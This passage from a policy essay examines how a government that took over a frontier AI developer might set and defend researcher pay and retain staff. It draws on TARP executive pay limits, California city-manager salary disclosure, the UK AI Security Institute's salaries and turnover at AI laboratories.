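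Exceptions to the cash limit also became more common. Feinberg approved them for 10 of 137 people in 2009, or 7%. His deputy, Patricia Geoghegan, took over as acting Special Master in 2010, and in 2011 the office approved them for 22 of 98, or 22%. Every company that asked for an exception for its chief executive got one, apart from Bank of America, whose chief executive was retiring. SIGTARP found that the office had no meaningful criteria for these decisions and had kept too few records for anyone to check whether it applied the median consistently.

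Total pay in the approved packages moved in the same direction. The 2012 figures come from SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013), which beSpacific quotes.

| Year | Packages | $1 million or more | $3 million or more | $5 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 137 | 68 (50%) | 47 (34%) | 31 (23%) |
| 2010 | 121 | 71 (59%) | 28 (23%) | 15 (12%) |
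| 2011 | 98 | 71 (72%) | 39 (40%) | 19 (19%) |
| 2012 | 69 | 68 (99%) | 37 (54%) | 16 (23%) |

These percentages overstate how much the office relaxed, because the group of companies kept changing. Citigroup and Bank of America left after 2009, which helps explain the drop in the largest packages in 2010. Chrysler, which paid much less than Wall Street, left in 2011, and its departure pushed up the 2012 percentages. Even so, the office approved all 18 raises that companies requested in 2012, Insurance Journal reported. Christy Romero, the inspector general, said the Treasury couldn't protect taxpayers while relying so heavily on "the pay proposed by companies" (GBH's *Watchdog Says Treasury OK'd Excessive Executive Pay At Bailed-Out Firms* (2013)).

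Feinberg acknowledged the pressure but said nobody had overruled him. He told the Congressional Oversight Panel in 2010 that Congress, Geithner and the administration had all made repayment his main goal, and that three of the seven companies had already repaid. In his final report he called the program a success and noted that most of the executives had stayed. In 2012 the office agreed to better document its exceptions and its use of market data.

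Geoghegan (2013), in *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report*, insisted that the office had limited excessive pay. According to DSNews, the letter put average pay for AIG's top 25 employees at the 48th percentile for similar jobs at similar companies. A year later, SIGTARP (2014) was still criticizing the Treasury for failing to control pay.

Both sides had a point, because they were measuring different things. Geoghegan could show that AIG paid roughly what its competitors did. But an official who ties pay to the market median accepts the market rate as the measure of what the job is worth, which supporters of limits had rejected. Feinberg's method changed how companies paid people more than it challenged the going rate.

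The limits also had little lasting effect on companies that could escape them. Citigroup's chief executive told SIGTARP that the pay restrictions were one reason it wanted to leave the program, and a former Bank of America executive called pay a major factor in the bank's decision to repay. Both companies left in December 2009, and their pay then rose. A nationalized AI developer could not leave by repaying the government, so employees who wanted to escape the limits would have to quit individually.

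### What an AI developer could use

The Special Master's office is probably the easiest part to copy. A small group outside the company could rule on the highest pay packages and publish its reasons, while packages below a set amount received automatic approval. Feinberg advised against extending his program to many more companies, but the government might take over only one AI developer. If the new office ruled on packages for 300 researchers, it would handle about twice as many as the Special Master did in his first main round. It would need written criteria for exceptions from the start, since SIGTARP's criticism was hardest to answer where the Special Master had none.

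The office could also recover pay that an employee had earned by misreporting results. At an AI laboratory, this could mean concealing a failed safety test, much as it means falsifying accounts at a bank. Performance goals could reward careful testing as well as faster progress, although managers would have to find measures that researchers couldn't easily manipulate.

Existing contracts would limit what any such office could do. Feinberg reviewed earlier payments at 419 TARP recipients and found that the top 25 earners at 179 of them had received $2.3 billion. He did not rule any of it contrary to the public interest, partly because the payments had been legal at the time. AIG disclosed that he even decided that restructuring three of its employees' retention contracts any further would go against the public interest. For the future, he suggested a "brake" policy that lets a company's board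 reduce or cancel pending payments in a financial crisis. An AI developer could adopt a similar policy to cover a takeover, but candidates would then value its stock awards less.

Feinberg's formula would barely reduce ordinary pay at Anthropic, where the average of $480,000 for salary and benefits is already under the $500,000 limit. If the office calculated the median from pay at other AI developers, it could approve the same $1.28 million total, with about $430,000 in restricted stock and $370,000 in salary stock. To lower pay substantially, a government would have to compare researchers with people at universities or national laboratories instead, which would mean deciding openly that the AI market pays too much.

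Even this modest version works only if the employer has shares to offer. Chrysler Financial was closing down and had none, so Feinberg approved a cash salary for its chief executive of $1.5 million in 2009 and $1.65 million in 2010. The limits were supposed to prevent cash salaries like those. A fully state-owned AI developer would also have no shares to offer, so it would face the same problem every year.

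Shares aren't enough if staff doubt the shares will be worth anything. Feinberg told SIGTARP that AIG considered its common stock essentially worthless in 2009. That year the company asked for cash raises of up to 550% for some of its top employees. AIG and Treasury officials instead devised a "phantom" stock for six of them, though Feinberg's office later switched them to ordinary AIG shares. AIG objected again in 2010 to using its own stock, but by 2011 it was proposing to pay employees in that stock, presumably because they had more confidence in the company.

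Confidence would be harder to build at an AI developer, because the government's own decisions could lower the share price. Suppose the government offers a researcher $800,000 a year in salary stock. The researcher expects a ban on commercial sales and thinks the shares will be worth only 60% as much by the time anyone can sell them. The offer is then worth $480,000 to the researcher, and the government would have to award about $1.33 million in stock to make up the difference and defend the larger number in public.

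A government could help by leaving some shares in private hands, so that outside investors set the price, and by committing in advance to how the company may earn money. It could also promise to buy the shares back at an independent valuation. But if the developer had no commercial business left, the valuer would have no profits on which to base a price, and the buyback would be another cash payment that Congress had to fund.

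## The case that money is not what keeps researchers

All the plans so far are based on the assumption that pay is the main reason researchers stay. Another view is that the most valuable researchers are already rich and choose an employer for its mission, colleagues and computing power, and for the freedom to follow their own ideas. If that is right, a government could match every private offer and still lose the people it most needed. It might also keep some of them for much less than they earn now.

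### Why pay has a weak hold on rich researchers

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, a former engineer at a leading laboratory, applied this view to state control. The history of AI companies gives it some support. OpenAI attracted top researchers when it was a nonprofit, though they had little prospect of making a fortune there. Senior staff later left over safety and founded Anthropic, even though this looked like a poor financial decision at the time. According to jhallard, a surprising share of the core researchers are now worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than the mission, prestige and interesting problems.

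A researcher with $50 million in savings could draw $2 million a year at a 4% return without working. Dropping from Anthropic's average of $1.28 million to a $400,000 federal salary would cost this person $880,000 a year, less than 2% of those savings. The researcher could easily afford to take the pay cut or to resign, and a $1 million retention payment wouldn't change much.

Recent hires with little vested stock are a different case, as jhallard accepts.

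### How a laboratory could come apart

In a scenario jhallard imagines, the government forces Anthropic to remove the refusals that make Claude unhelpful for some military and surveillance work. Nobody quits at first, but employees stop working late, communicate more formally and write things down to protect themselves. Anthropic delivers the altered model in twice the usual time.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect this kind of lost effort. If 200 core researchers cut their working week from 80 hours to 60, the laboratory would lose as many hours as if 50 of them had resigned, but its turnover figures would not change.

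Then three or four important people leave within a month. They are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The forced change affects their work most directly, and they can afford to give up unvested shares. Managers reorganize the teams, and new people must learn fragile systems that their predecessors never fully documented. This "reorg tax", as jhallard calls it, slows projects that have nothing to do with the government.

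Money becomes important only later. Investors see the conflict and resignations and value the company less. It struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances divide the staff into those who may discuss a project and those who may not. By now the employees' shares have lost much of their value, and the people who came for the money start looking for other jobs.

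A retention payment would help mainly with that last group. It would also have to be larger by then, because it would be replacing shares that the earlier resignations had helped to devalue. A government would therefore have a financial reason to care about the first few resignations, even if the people leaving didn't want more money.

The scenario is a thought experiment whose details jhallard says are invented. It starts with an unwilling company and an order that many of its staff would find objectionable. A takeover that the founders supported, or one meant to slow down a dangerous race, might not cause the first loss of effort. Some employees also could not leave so freely, because many work in the United States on visas, which the government could renew quickly or slowly depending on where they worked. But jhallard suspects that using visas this way could do more damage than seizing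 computers, and it still wouldn't make anyone work hard.

### What researchers have turned down

The best-known test came in 2025, when Meta tried to recruit from its rivals with packages of around $100 million. Amodei refused to raise pay at Anthropic in response and told staff that the company would not compromise its principles. Fortune (2025) reported that he was confident people were there because "they truly believe in the mission". TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives this as his explanation for how Anthropic kept its staff without raising pay to compete with Meta's offers.

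Staying at Anthropic turned out to pay very well, though. By the time the company listed its shares, the stock and options that the Amodeis received in 2025 were worth about nineteen times their reported value. At that rate, an employee with $5.3 million of similar awards would have had about $100 million. Nobody could have counted on this in 2025, but an optimistic employee could have turned Meta down partly for financial reasons.

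People have also left employers that paid them extremely well. Google spent more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern language models, and part of his start-up's team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A year earlier, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described engineers moving to Anthropic even though its rivals tried to keep them with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements.

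But a researcher who gives up a large sum by leaving one laboratory may be offered as much or more at another. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, attributes much of the movement between laboratories to "life-changing paychecks". Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) supports a mixed explanation. Some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others said they cared deeply about computing power, influence over what the company built and freedom to choose their technical approach.

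Nearly all these people were choosing between employers that could make them rich. The Next Web points out that when every laboratory can pay millions, pay no longer distinguishes them, so the mission influences the decision more. That doesn't mean the mission would outweigh an 80% pay cut.

The non-monetary attractions can also work against a government. In *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, Woo reports that one question raised in the bidding was "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" A state-run developer that fell behind its rivals would lose some of its appeal to people who want to work on the best models, and would find it hard to win them back with higher salaries.

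### Staff pressure on the companies

Researchers have also used their position to change what their employers do. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called off a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI-industry political group that some of the company's researchers had publicly attacked. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

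Some of this pressure concerned the government directly. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed open letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with Washington, and more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Curi also found that researchers had made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company and the Pentagon clashed over how the military could use its models. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed the criticism.

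It's hard to say how much the staff achieved. OpenAI said its policies followed from what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also reacting to a public backlash. Most of the protesters stayed in their jobs. Their protest is good evidence that they care about how people use the models, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it doesn't show how many would resign.

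A government would probably find AI researchers harder to manage than private companies do. Companies let their top researchers argue about the AI race in public, often on social media. Officials could not give people doing classified work that much freedom. Federal law also forbids government employees to strike, so resignation would be one of the few strong protests available to them.

### The British institute

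The United Kingdom has shown that a state can recruit from the leading laboratories at much lower pay. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Former OpenAI and Google employees work there, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

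A job advertisement that closed in September 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, gives the pay for researchers and engineers:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
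| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance nearly doubles base salary at the top level. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at level 7. At $1.30 to the pound, the £145,000 salary is about $189,000, or 15% of Anthropic's average compensation. An American agency could pay that much under the ordinary General Schedule ceiling of $197,200.

The AI Security Institute can offer unusual work instead. Its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, promises access to models before their release, plenty of computing power, influence over policy, and research "without product pressure". The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, whereas the US government generally reserves civil service posts for citizens.

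The institute also had to change how it hired. Candidates were used to going from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute fill certain specialist jobs without the usual open competition, as long as candidates went through technical and behavioral interviews. This could matter to the US government too, since slow hiring delayed its Tech Force.

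There is much less evidence about whether people stay. The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a new head. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an undated advertisement under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, gives a figure of around 250. The institute may have shrunk or counted its staff differently. Its recruitment page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but two senior departures are weak evidence about everyone else. Some departures may also be planned, because the commission describes its hiring exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period.

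The institute's main attraction for researchers depends partly on outside cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. A government that owned a developer would control its own models and computers, so it could more reliably promise researchers access to them.

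### Choosing public service and being transferred to it

The British institute's staff applied for their jobs knowing what they would earn, whereas Anthropic's staff chose a private company, and a takeover would change their employer without their consent. If 3% of AI researchers would accept an 85% pay cut to work for a government, the government could hire 300 from a pool of 10,000, enough to replace the institute's technical staff more than twice over. The same 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be only 159 people.

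That comparison somewhat understates the takeover's ability to keep staff, because current employees have reasons to stay that don't apply to recruits. They like their colleagues, they may want to finish a project, and staying requires no action.

Researchers' reasons for joining matter more than pay. Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic for "some responsible or positive practice" and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). A state could continue a practice such as careful safety testing. But if someone joined because Anthropic restricts military use of Claude, a takeover meant to lift those restrictions would remove that person's reason for working there, and a higher salary might even make the new purpose look worse.

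Axios first reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei was concerned about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described how Anthropic looks for this in its culture interview, which includes the question about the stock falling to zero. Two former employees said the question was new, although online posts suggest that candidates were already hearing it in 2025.

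The interview may not reveal much. Mills notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, and anyone who prepares that carefully will know which answer the company wants. It is safer for a government to assume that a fast-growing developer employs many people whose devotion to the mission has never required a sacrifice.

### What happens when AI does more of the research

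This view depends on researchers being hard to replace, and the laboratories are trying to make them easier to replace by having AI systems do as much of the work of building new models as possible. jhallard thinks support, operations and finance jobs would probably go first, followed by much of the software engineering. Pressure can easily break a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers. If it needed only 15 executives to supervise automated research, it would be more like an ordinary defense contractor, and the government has plenty of experience replacing executives and putting its own people on boards.

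This gives a government a reason to wait until most of the research is automated before taking control, since fewer people could then damage the laboratory by leaving. But jhallard doubts that politicians would be patient enough. Axios reports that some researchers want to secure their money now, while their skills are still scarce.

Automation might also give the remaining staff more bargaining power. As jhallard acknowledges, the last 50 staff could be the ones whose judgment no system can copy. Five resignations would remove 2.5% of a group of 200 but 10% of a group of 50. Fifty people can also agree on a joint threat to leave more easily than 200 can.

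At the $30 million a year that Epoch AI estimated for the most sought-after researchers, 200 people would cost $6 billion a year and 50 would cost $1.5 billion, or $4.5 billion if each of the 50 demanded three times as much. The government could afford the 50 more easily, but many of them would already be so rich that the money might not persuade them.

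## Whether lower pay would make researchers leave

A government that plans to pay less than the market needs to estimate how many irreplaceable people it would lose, how quickly, and to which employers. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers. The closest evidence concerns executives at companies the US government bailed out, city managers in California, and researchers who move between private laboratories.

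Economists express the effect of pay on resignations as an elasticity, the percentage by which resignations rise when pay falls by 1%. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's researchers leave in a normal year and the government cuts pay by 10%. Departures would rise by a tenth, to 11% a year, if the elasticity were 1, and more than double, to 21%, if it were 11. Dropping from Anthropic's average of $1.28 million to a $400,000 federal salary would be a cut of about 69%. It is a big assumption that the same elasticities would hold for a cut that large, but if they did, departures would rise to 17% a year, which the laboratory could cope with, or to 86%, which would make it collapse.

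A total like this can hide the departures that matter most. The start-up Character.AI lost Noam Shazeer and its other founder to Google and carried on without them, but filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese essay on who sets AI pay. The company may have failed for other reasons too, but its turnover rate would have been a poor measure of what it lost when two people left.

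Early departure figures can also be misleading. A researcher who is due a retention payment in March has a good reason to wait until April to resign, so a government could see almost no departures for months and then many at once.

### The best job elsewhere

Someone deciding whether to stay compares the government's offer with their outside option, the best job they could take elsewhere. That depends on how much of the industry the government controls. In this table the salary at the state-run developer is $400,000. The first private salary is Anthropic's average, and the other figures are invented:

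| What the government controls | Best job elsewhere | What that job is worth to the researcher | Yearly loss from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US developer | The same work at a US rival | $1.28 million | $880,000 |
| All leading US developers, with no strong rivals abroad | A job at a trading firm or ordinary technology company | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| All leading US developers, with strong rivals abroad | The same work abroad for $1.28 million, less $400,000 for the trouble of moving | $880,000 | $480,000 |

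A government that took over only one developer would find it hardest to keep its researchers. Seerning argues that companies base their offers to a researcher on what they would lose if a competitor hired that person. If so, rivals would bid most for the staff of a state-run laboratory when its models were ahead. They might also hire a whole team, as Microsoft did when it hired nearly all of the start-up Inflection's staff in a deal that included a $620 million license fee.

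Outside the Beltway's *Top Employees Flee Pay-Limited Firms* quotes a press report that executives were leaving bailed-out companies in 2009 for companies under less scrutiny, including competitors that had already repaid the government. The report attributed the departures to the uncertainty of working under close supervision from Washington, so some executives may have left before anyone cut their pay.

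Controlling every leading US developer would remove the most attractive alternatives, but the government would have to decide which companies count as part of the industry. Researchers could move to a company just outside the definition, or start one. The law article *Paying for Risk* similarly argues that bank regulators must consider the other financial firms that compete for the same people. It proposes limiting how easily bankers below executive level can move to these firms, and how far new employers can compensate recruits for what they lose by leaving.

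That second restriction could work well on AI researchers, because unvested shares give them little reason to stay if a rival will replace what they forfeit. But to enforce it, the government would have to regulate pay at every company that might hire a researcher, including companies it had decided not to take over.

Foreign laboratories would probably attract fewer people, since moving abroad is disruptive and the United States could restrict what researchers take with them. But each departure could do more damage if the researcher went to a country the government saw as a rival. In 2009 the bailed-out companies warned the Special Master, Kenneth Feinberg, that their executives might leave for China. A year later he told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the executives were "still there", according to SIGTARP. An AI researcher would have a better chance of finding similar work in China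 than a General Motors executive did.

Private job offers also depend on how much money the industry has. Seerning reports that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centers and AI chips in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, and that technology companies were borrowing much more. If investors stopped funding this spending, private offers would fall and a government salary would look better. A government that took over the developer during a slump might therefore keep most of the staff with pay that would be too low to keep them during a boom.

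### Why researchers in California can join a rival

In many places, an employer can make it harder for rivals to hire its staff by using non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. These agreements are almost always void in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code invalidates contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since 2024 state law has also covered agreements signed elsewhere and let employees sue employers who try to enforce void ones.

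The main exception covers people who sell a business. An owner who sells all their shares may promise the buyer not to compete with the business. A government buying Anthropic might obtain such promises from the seven founders but would have trouble extending them to thousands of employees. Courts look for a real sale of the business's goodwill, and have rejected attempts to use an ordinary employee's small shareholding as an excuse to restrain them. The seller also has to agree, which could be a problem if the government took the shares by force.

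Trade secret law still forbids departing researchers from taking documents or using their former employer's secrets. But California courts won't bar someone from a job just because they would find it hard not to use what they know. A researcher who remembers that a training method failed can steer a new employer away from it without copying any files, and that would be hard to prove.

The federal government could discourage departures more strongly than a private employer can, because it could classify the laboratory's methods. Researchers could still join a rival, but they would risk prison if they disclosed those methods there, which would make them less valuable to hire. Classification would also make recruitment harder, because candidates who knew that several years of work would be hard to use elsewhere would reasonably ask for more money before starting.

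Making the researchers federal employees would do little to stop them from leaving for competitors. The law on former officials mainly restricts them from representing others before the government on matters they handled, and it doesn't generally prevent them from doing research for a rival.

### How many executives stayed under the pay limits

Feinberg's own figures are the main evidence that people will accept pay limits. He cut the covered executives' total pay by about half on average, and reported that 84% of them stayed with their companies between his first rulings in October 2009 and the next ones in March 2010. He concluded that "some skepticism is warranted" when companies predict that restructuring pay will drive executives out.

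SIGTARP replied that the retention rate "has little meaning". It left out Bank of America and Citigroup, which had repaid their special assistance by then, and it ignored everyone who had left before the first rulings. Each company's list of its 25 highest earners included anyone who had been there at the start of 2009, and by October many of them had gone:

| Company | Of the top 25, still there for the October 2009 ruling | Share of those who stayed until the 2010 ruling |
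|---|---|---|
| AIG | 13 | 62% |
| Bank of America | 13 | Not counted |
| Chrysler | 25 | 92% |
| Chrysler Financial | 22 | 77% |
| Citigroup | 21 | Not counted |
| General Motors | 20 | 91% |
| Ally | 23 | 91% |

Across the seven companies, 38 of 175 people had left before Feinberg ruled on anyone's pay, and 24 of those 38 were from AIG or Bank of America. The five companies in his retention figure had 125 people on their lists at the start of 2009 and still employed 88 of them (70%) in March 2010. AIG had kept 8 of its 25. Some of these people retired or lost their jobs, so counting every departure overstates how many resigned over pay.

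The 84% retention rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only five months. Losing 16 of 104 people in that time is a pace of about a third a year, though the true annual rate was probably lower because executives often leave around the end of the year.

Bigger pay cuts did not clearly lead to more departures. Total pay for the top executives fell by 86% from 2008 levels at Ally and by about a fifth at General Motors, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, yet both companies kept 91% of the people in Feinberg's count. Chrysler's executives told SIGTARP that the company would be unable to retain people at its current pay, although it had kept 92%.

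Executives probably stayed because Feinberg tied pay to the market median, so someone who resigned could not expect a much better offer on average. Even after the 86% cut, packages at Ally ranged from $1.2 million to $8.45 million. Executives were earning far less than in 2008, but it was also harder to find an employer who would match their 2008 pay. *Despite Pay Limits, Executives Remain at Bailed-Out Firms* (Allen, 2010) cites news reports that the weak economy and loyalty to the companies may also have kept people in their jobs.

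Feinberg's experience shows that most executives will accept a large pay cut when the market has fallen too. But it doesn't help much in predicting what researchers would do if the government paid them a third of what a rival was offering.

The limits may have hurt recruitment more than retention. A General Motors executive told SIGTARP that several potential candidates for chief financial officer had refused to interview because of the pay rules. Others had not applied for jobs there, partly because they had seen protesters at the homes of executives whose companies had received government help. Arguing for looser limits, AIG's chief executive, Robert Benmosche, said, "You don't always lose people, but you lose their hearts and minds." He was describing the same hidden loss of effort that jhallard imagined at an AI laboratory.

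### Banks that refused the money or repaid it early

Hundreds of ordinary banks also took TARP money, and studies of them appear less favorable to the pay limits. Cadman, Carter and Lynch examined 263 publicly traded banks that the government had approved for aid. According to a summary by Boston College, 35 of them turned it down, and banks with higher chief executive pay were more likely to do so. The banks that took the money had higher executive turnover than those that refused. Refusing didn't seem to harm a bank's performance.

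But the banks that took aid were different from the others from the start. Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, found that strong banks opted out of the main program. Troubled banks tend to lose more managers anyway, because boards and regulators push some out and others leave before things get worse. Suppose strong banks lose 10% of their executives a year and weak banks lose 20%, and pay limits have no effect. If only the weak banks take aid, turnover will be twice as high at the aided banks, and the pay limits will seem to be responsible.

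Studies of early repayment have the same problem. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks whose chief executives were highly paid in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program in 2009. But the banks that left early were also larger, had better results and more capital, and held fewer troubled loans, so they could afford to repay. A study can adjust for differences that appear in the banks' accounts, but not for everything a bank's board knows about next year's losses.

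Even so, pay probably influenced these decisions. Bayazitova and Shivdasani also concluded that concerns about executive pay led banks to reject or leave the program, and executives at the largest banks said much the same. But this is evidence about what companies did, and executives who could get their employer to repay the government didn't need to resign.

Citigroup's officials told SIGTARP that they had expected from the beginning to be under Feinberg's rules for 2009 only. The rules applied to the bank for about ten weeks after his first ruling. Employees unhappy with their pay could wait for the rules to end. Staff at a nationalized AI developer would have no such end date, so more of them might leave.

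TARP put the tightest pay limits on some of the weakest companies, whereas a government would probably want the strongest AI laboratory, whose researchers receive the best offers. The companies' own troubles may have caused some of the departures that the TARP studies attribute to pay limits. But the studies may also understate the effect of limits on people whom many employers want.

### City managers in California

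The most worrying estimate for a government comes from California's city managers, who run city administrations for elected councils and are usually the highest-paid city employees. In July 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the city manager of Bell, a city of about 35,000 people, was earning close to $800,000 a year. California responded by requiring every city to post salaries online.

*Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas, 2014) compared cities that were disclosing their managers' pay for the first time with the roughly 63% of cities that had already done so. In the first-time cities, managers' pay fell by about 7% relative to the others, and the rate at which managers quit or retired rose by about 75%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an elasticity of about 11, which Mas notes is much higher than earlier research had found.

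Before the new rule, managers had left voluntarily in 25% of these cities over three years. The rule raised that share by 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on which other factors Mas controlled for. The increase was larger where managers had earned at least $200,000, which is also where the pay cuts were deepest.

Mas found that 41% of the managers who left newly disclosing cities retired on their pensions, 33% moved to another city or public body and 13% went to the private sector. The rest were unaccounted for. Those who found another city manager job in California earned 14% more on average than in their old one. Their situation was quite similar to a takeover of a single AI developer, because pay had fallen only at some employers and plenty of others wanted the same skills.

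Replacing the managers wasn't easy either. Among 77 cities that had paid at least $200,000, the average vacancy rose from 100 days to 153 in newly disclosing cities. In the other cities, it fell from 122 days to 109. The share of new managers who had run a city or county before fell from 42% to 22% in the newly disclosing cities, but only from 44% to 40% in the others. New managers were as likely as before to have a master's degree and had as many years of public service. Mas calls these hiring figures suggestive because they come from a small number of online biographies.

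There are good reasons not to apply an elasticity of 11 to AI researchers. It attributes all the extra departures to a 7% pay cut, although some of the managers may have left because of public arguments about their salaries. Mas suggests that the managers either had other options almost as good as their jobs or resented the pay cut. A takeover could make researchers resent both lower pay and public arguments about it, but a government can't use the calculation to work out how much of the problem more money would solve.

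The two groups of cities also had different turnover before the rule, with managers about 22 percentage points less likely to leave the newly disclosing cities over three years. Afterwards the two rates were almost the same. The rule may have caused the whole change, but cities with unusually few departures in one period often have more in the next, so part of the rise in departures may have been a return to normal.

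Mas's study is still better evidence than the bank comparisons, because the state imposed the rule on every city and even strong cities could not avoid it. It suggests that a small, public pay cut can lead people to quit if they have similar jobs to go to.

### Movement between AI laboratories

AI researchers already change jobs often, even at companies that pay them extremely well. Seerning reports figures from People in AI, a firm that analyzes LinkedIn profiles. Meta, known for making the largest offers in the industry, hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in the year to August 2026. People in AI put Meta's yearly turnover at about 19%, the highest of four leading laboratories.

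The count does not show why people left or whether they were the ones with enormous pay packages, and it may include people Meta dismissed. It also relies on self-reported LinkedIn data, which Seerning warns is good only for rough comparisons between companies.

The number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150% over the year. Nearly three-quarters (74%) had joined within the previous twelve months, and the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Seerning points out that these short tenures mostly reflect fast hiring, but the figures also imply more departures than one might expect. For every 100 researchers at the start of the year, there were about 250 at the end, and if 74% of those were new, only about 65 of the original 100 remained.

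The other 35 had not necessarily left the company. People in AI finds researchers by searching for keywords, so someone promoted to a management job could drop out of the count. Even if all 35 had left, they would be 14% of the larger group, less than Meta's 19%. The company is growing so quickly that the same departures can look alarming or ordinary depending on which total one divides by.

The most extreme case is the recruit with the reported billion-dollar package, whom Kabir does not name. If the package vested evenly over four years, the recruit gave up about $750 million by leaving Meta after one year. That suggests a retention payment would have done little to keep this person, but it is one case, and a new employer may have made up some of the loss.

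Researchers' moves between well-paid jobs show little about how they would respond to a pay cut, but they help estimate how many people a state-run developer would have to replace even if it didn't cut pay. If it had 300 essential researchers and lost 19% of them a year, as Meta did, it would need to hire 57 replacements in the first year. If its salaries drove no one else away but attracted no one new, about 159 of the 300 would remain after three years.

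A government could therefore retain its existing staff at a normal rate and still be left without a working laboratory within a few years if it could not hire replacements. The trouble General Motors and the California cities had hiring may matter more than Feinberg's retention rate.

### What would give a better answer

The developers could answer much of this question from their own personnel records. For example, two equally senior researchers might have joined Anthropic a few months apart, each with $2 million of stock vesting over four years, one when the company valued its shares at $20 and the other when it valued them at $83. At $88 a share, the first grant would be worth $8.8 million and the second about $2.1 million. Rivals would probably offer both researchers similar jobs, but the first would have far more to lose by leaving.

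If the second group resigned much more often than the first, pay would be keeping people from leaving. If both resigned at about the same rate, a government could worry less about matching market pay. The comparison would work best for people hired just before and just after a jump in the share price, because they would otherwise be fairly similar. A government would also need to know what rivals had offered, how much of the lost stock those rivals had replaced, and which departures had delayed the work.

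Pay limits that cover a whole industry could help show whether researchers would leave if a government controlled every domestic developer. The European Union limited bankers' bonuses from 2014, but banks could still raise salaries, so the limit is a poor test of lower total pay. Israel went further in 2016 with a law that generally limits the highest pay at banks and insurers to 35 times what their lowest-paid worker earns. Bankers there couldn't escape the limit just by moving to another Israeli bank. Comparing their departures with those of senior managers in other Israeli industries would be closer to the AI case than the American bailouts are, especially if the records showed how many went abroad.

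Britain's AI Security Institute could provide the most direct evidence, because it already employs people from leading laboratories at much lower pay. Records of how many leave each year, where they go and what they earn there would show whether low pay becomes harder to accept over time. But those records would only cover people who had chosen government work. To learn about the others, a government could survey a developer's staff anonymously, before any takeover, about what they would do at several different salaries. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but their answers would at least show whether the researchers the government most needed were thinking about leaving over the money.

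## What pay plan the public would accept

Even if a government knew what pay its researchers would accept, Congress might not let it pay them that much. The AIG dispute lasted about a year and concerned a unit that was closing down. Two longer cases are more useful for a laboratory that the state wants to keep running: the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government took over in 2008, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company that sets its own pay.

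### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after the takeover

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee the payments to investors. On September 6, 2008, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship and took over all the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. They remained private companies, and their roughly 11,000 employees did not become civil servants.

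In *Statement of Edward J. DeMarco* (2011), FHFA's acting director described the effect on pay to a House committee. The two chief executives lost their jobs and got no severance. They also lost roughly two-thirds of their previously reported pay when the share prices collapsed. Many ordinary employees lost a large part of their life savings, which they had kept in the shares.

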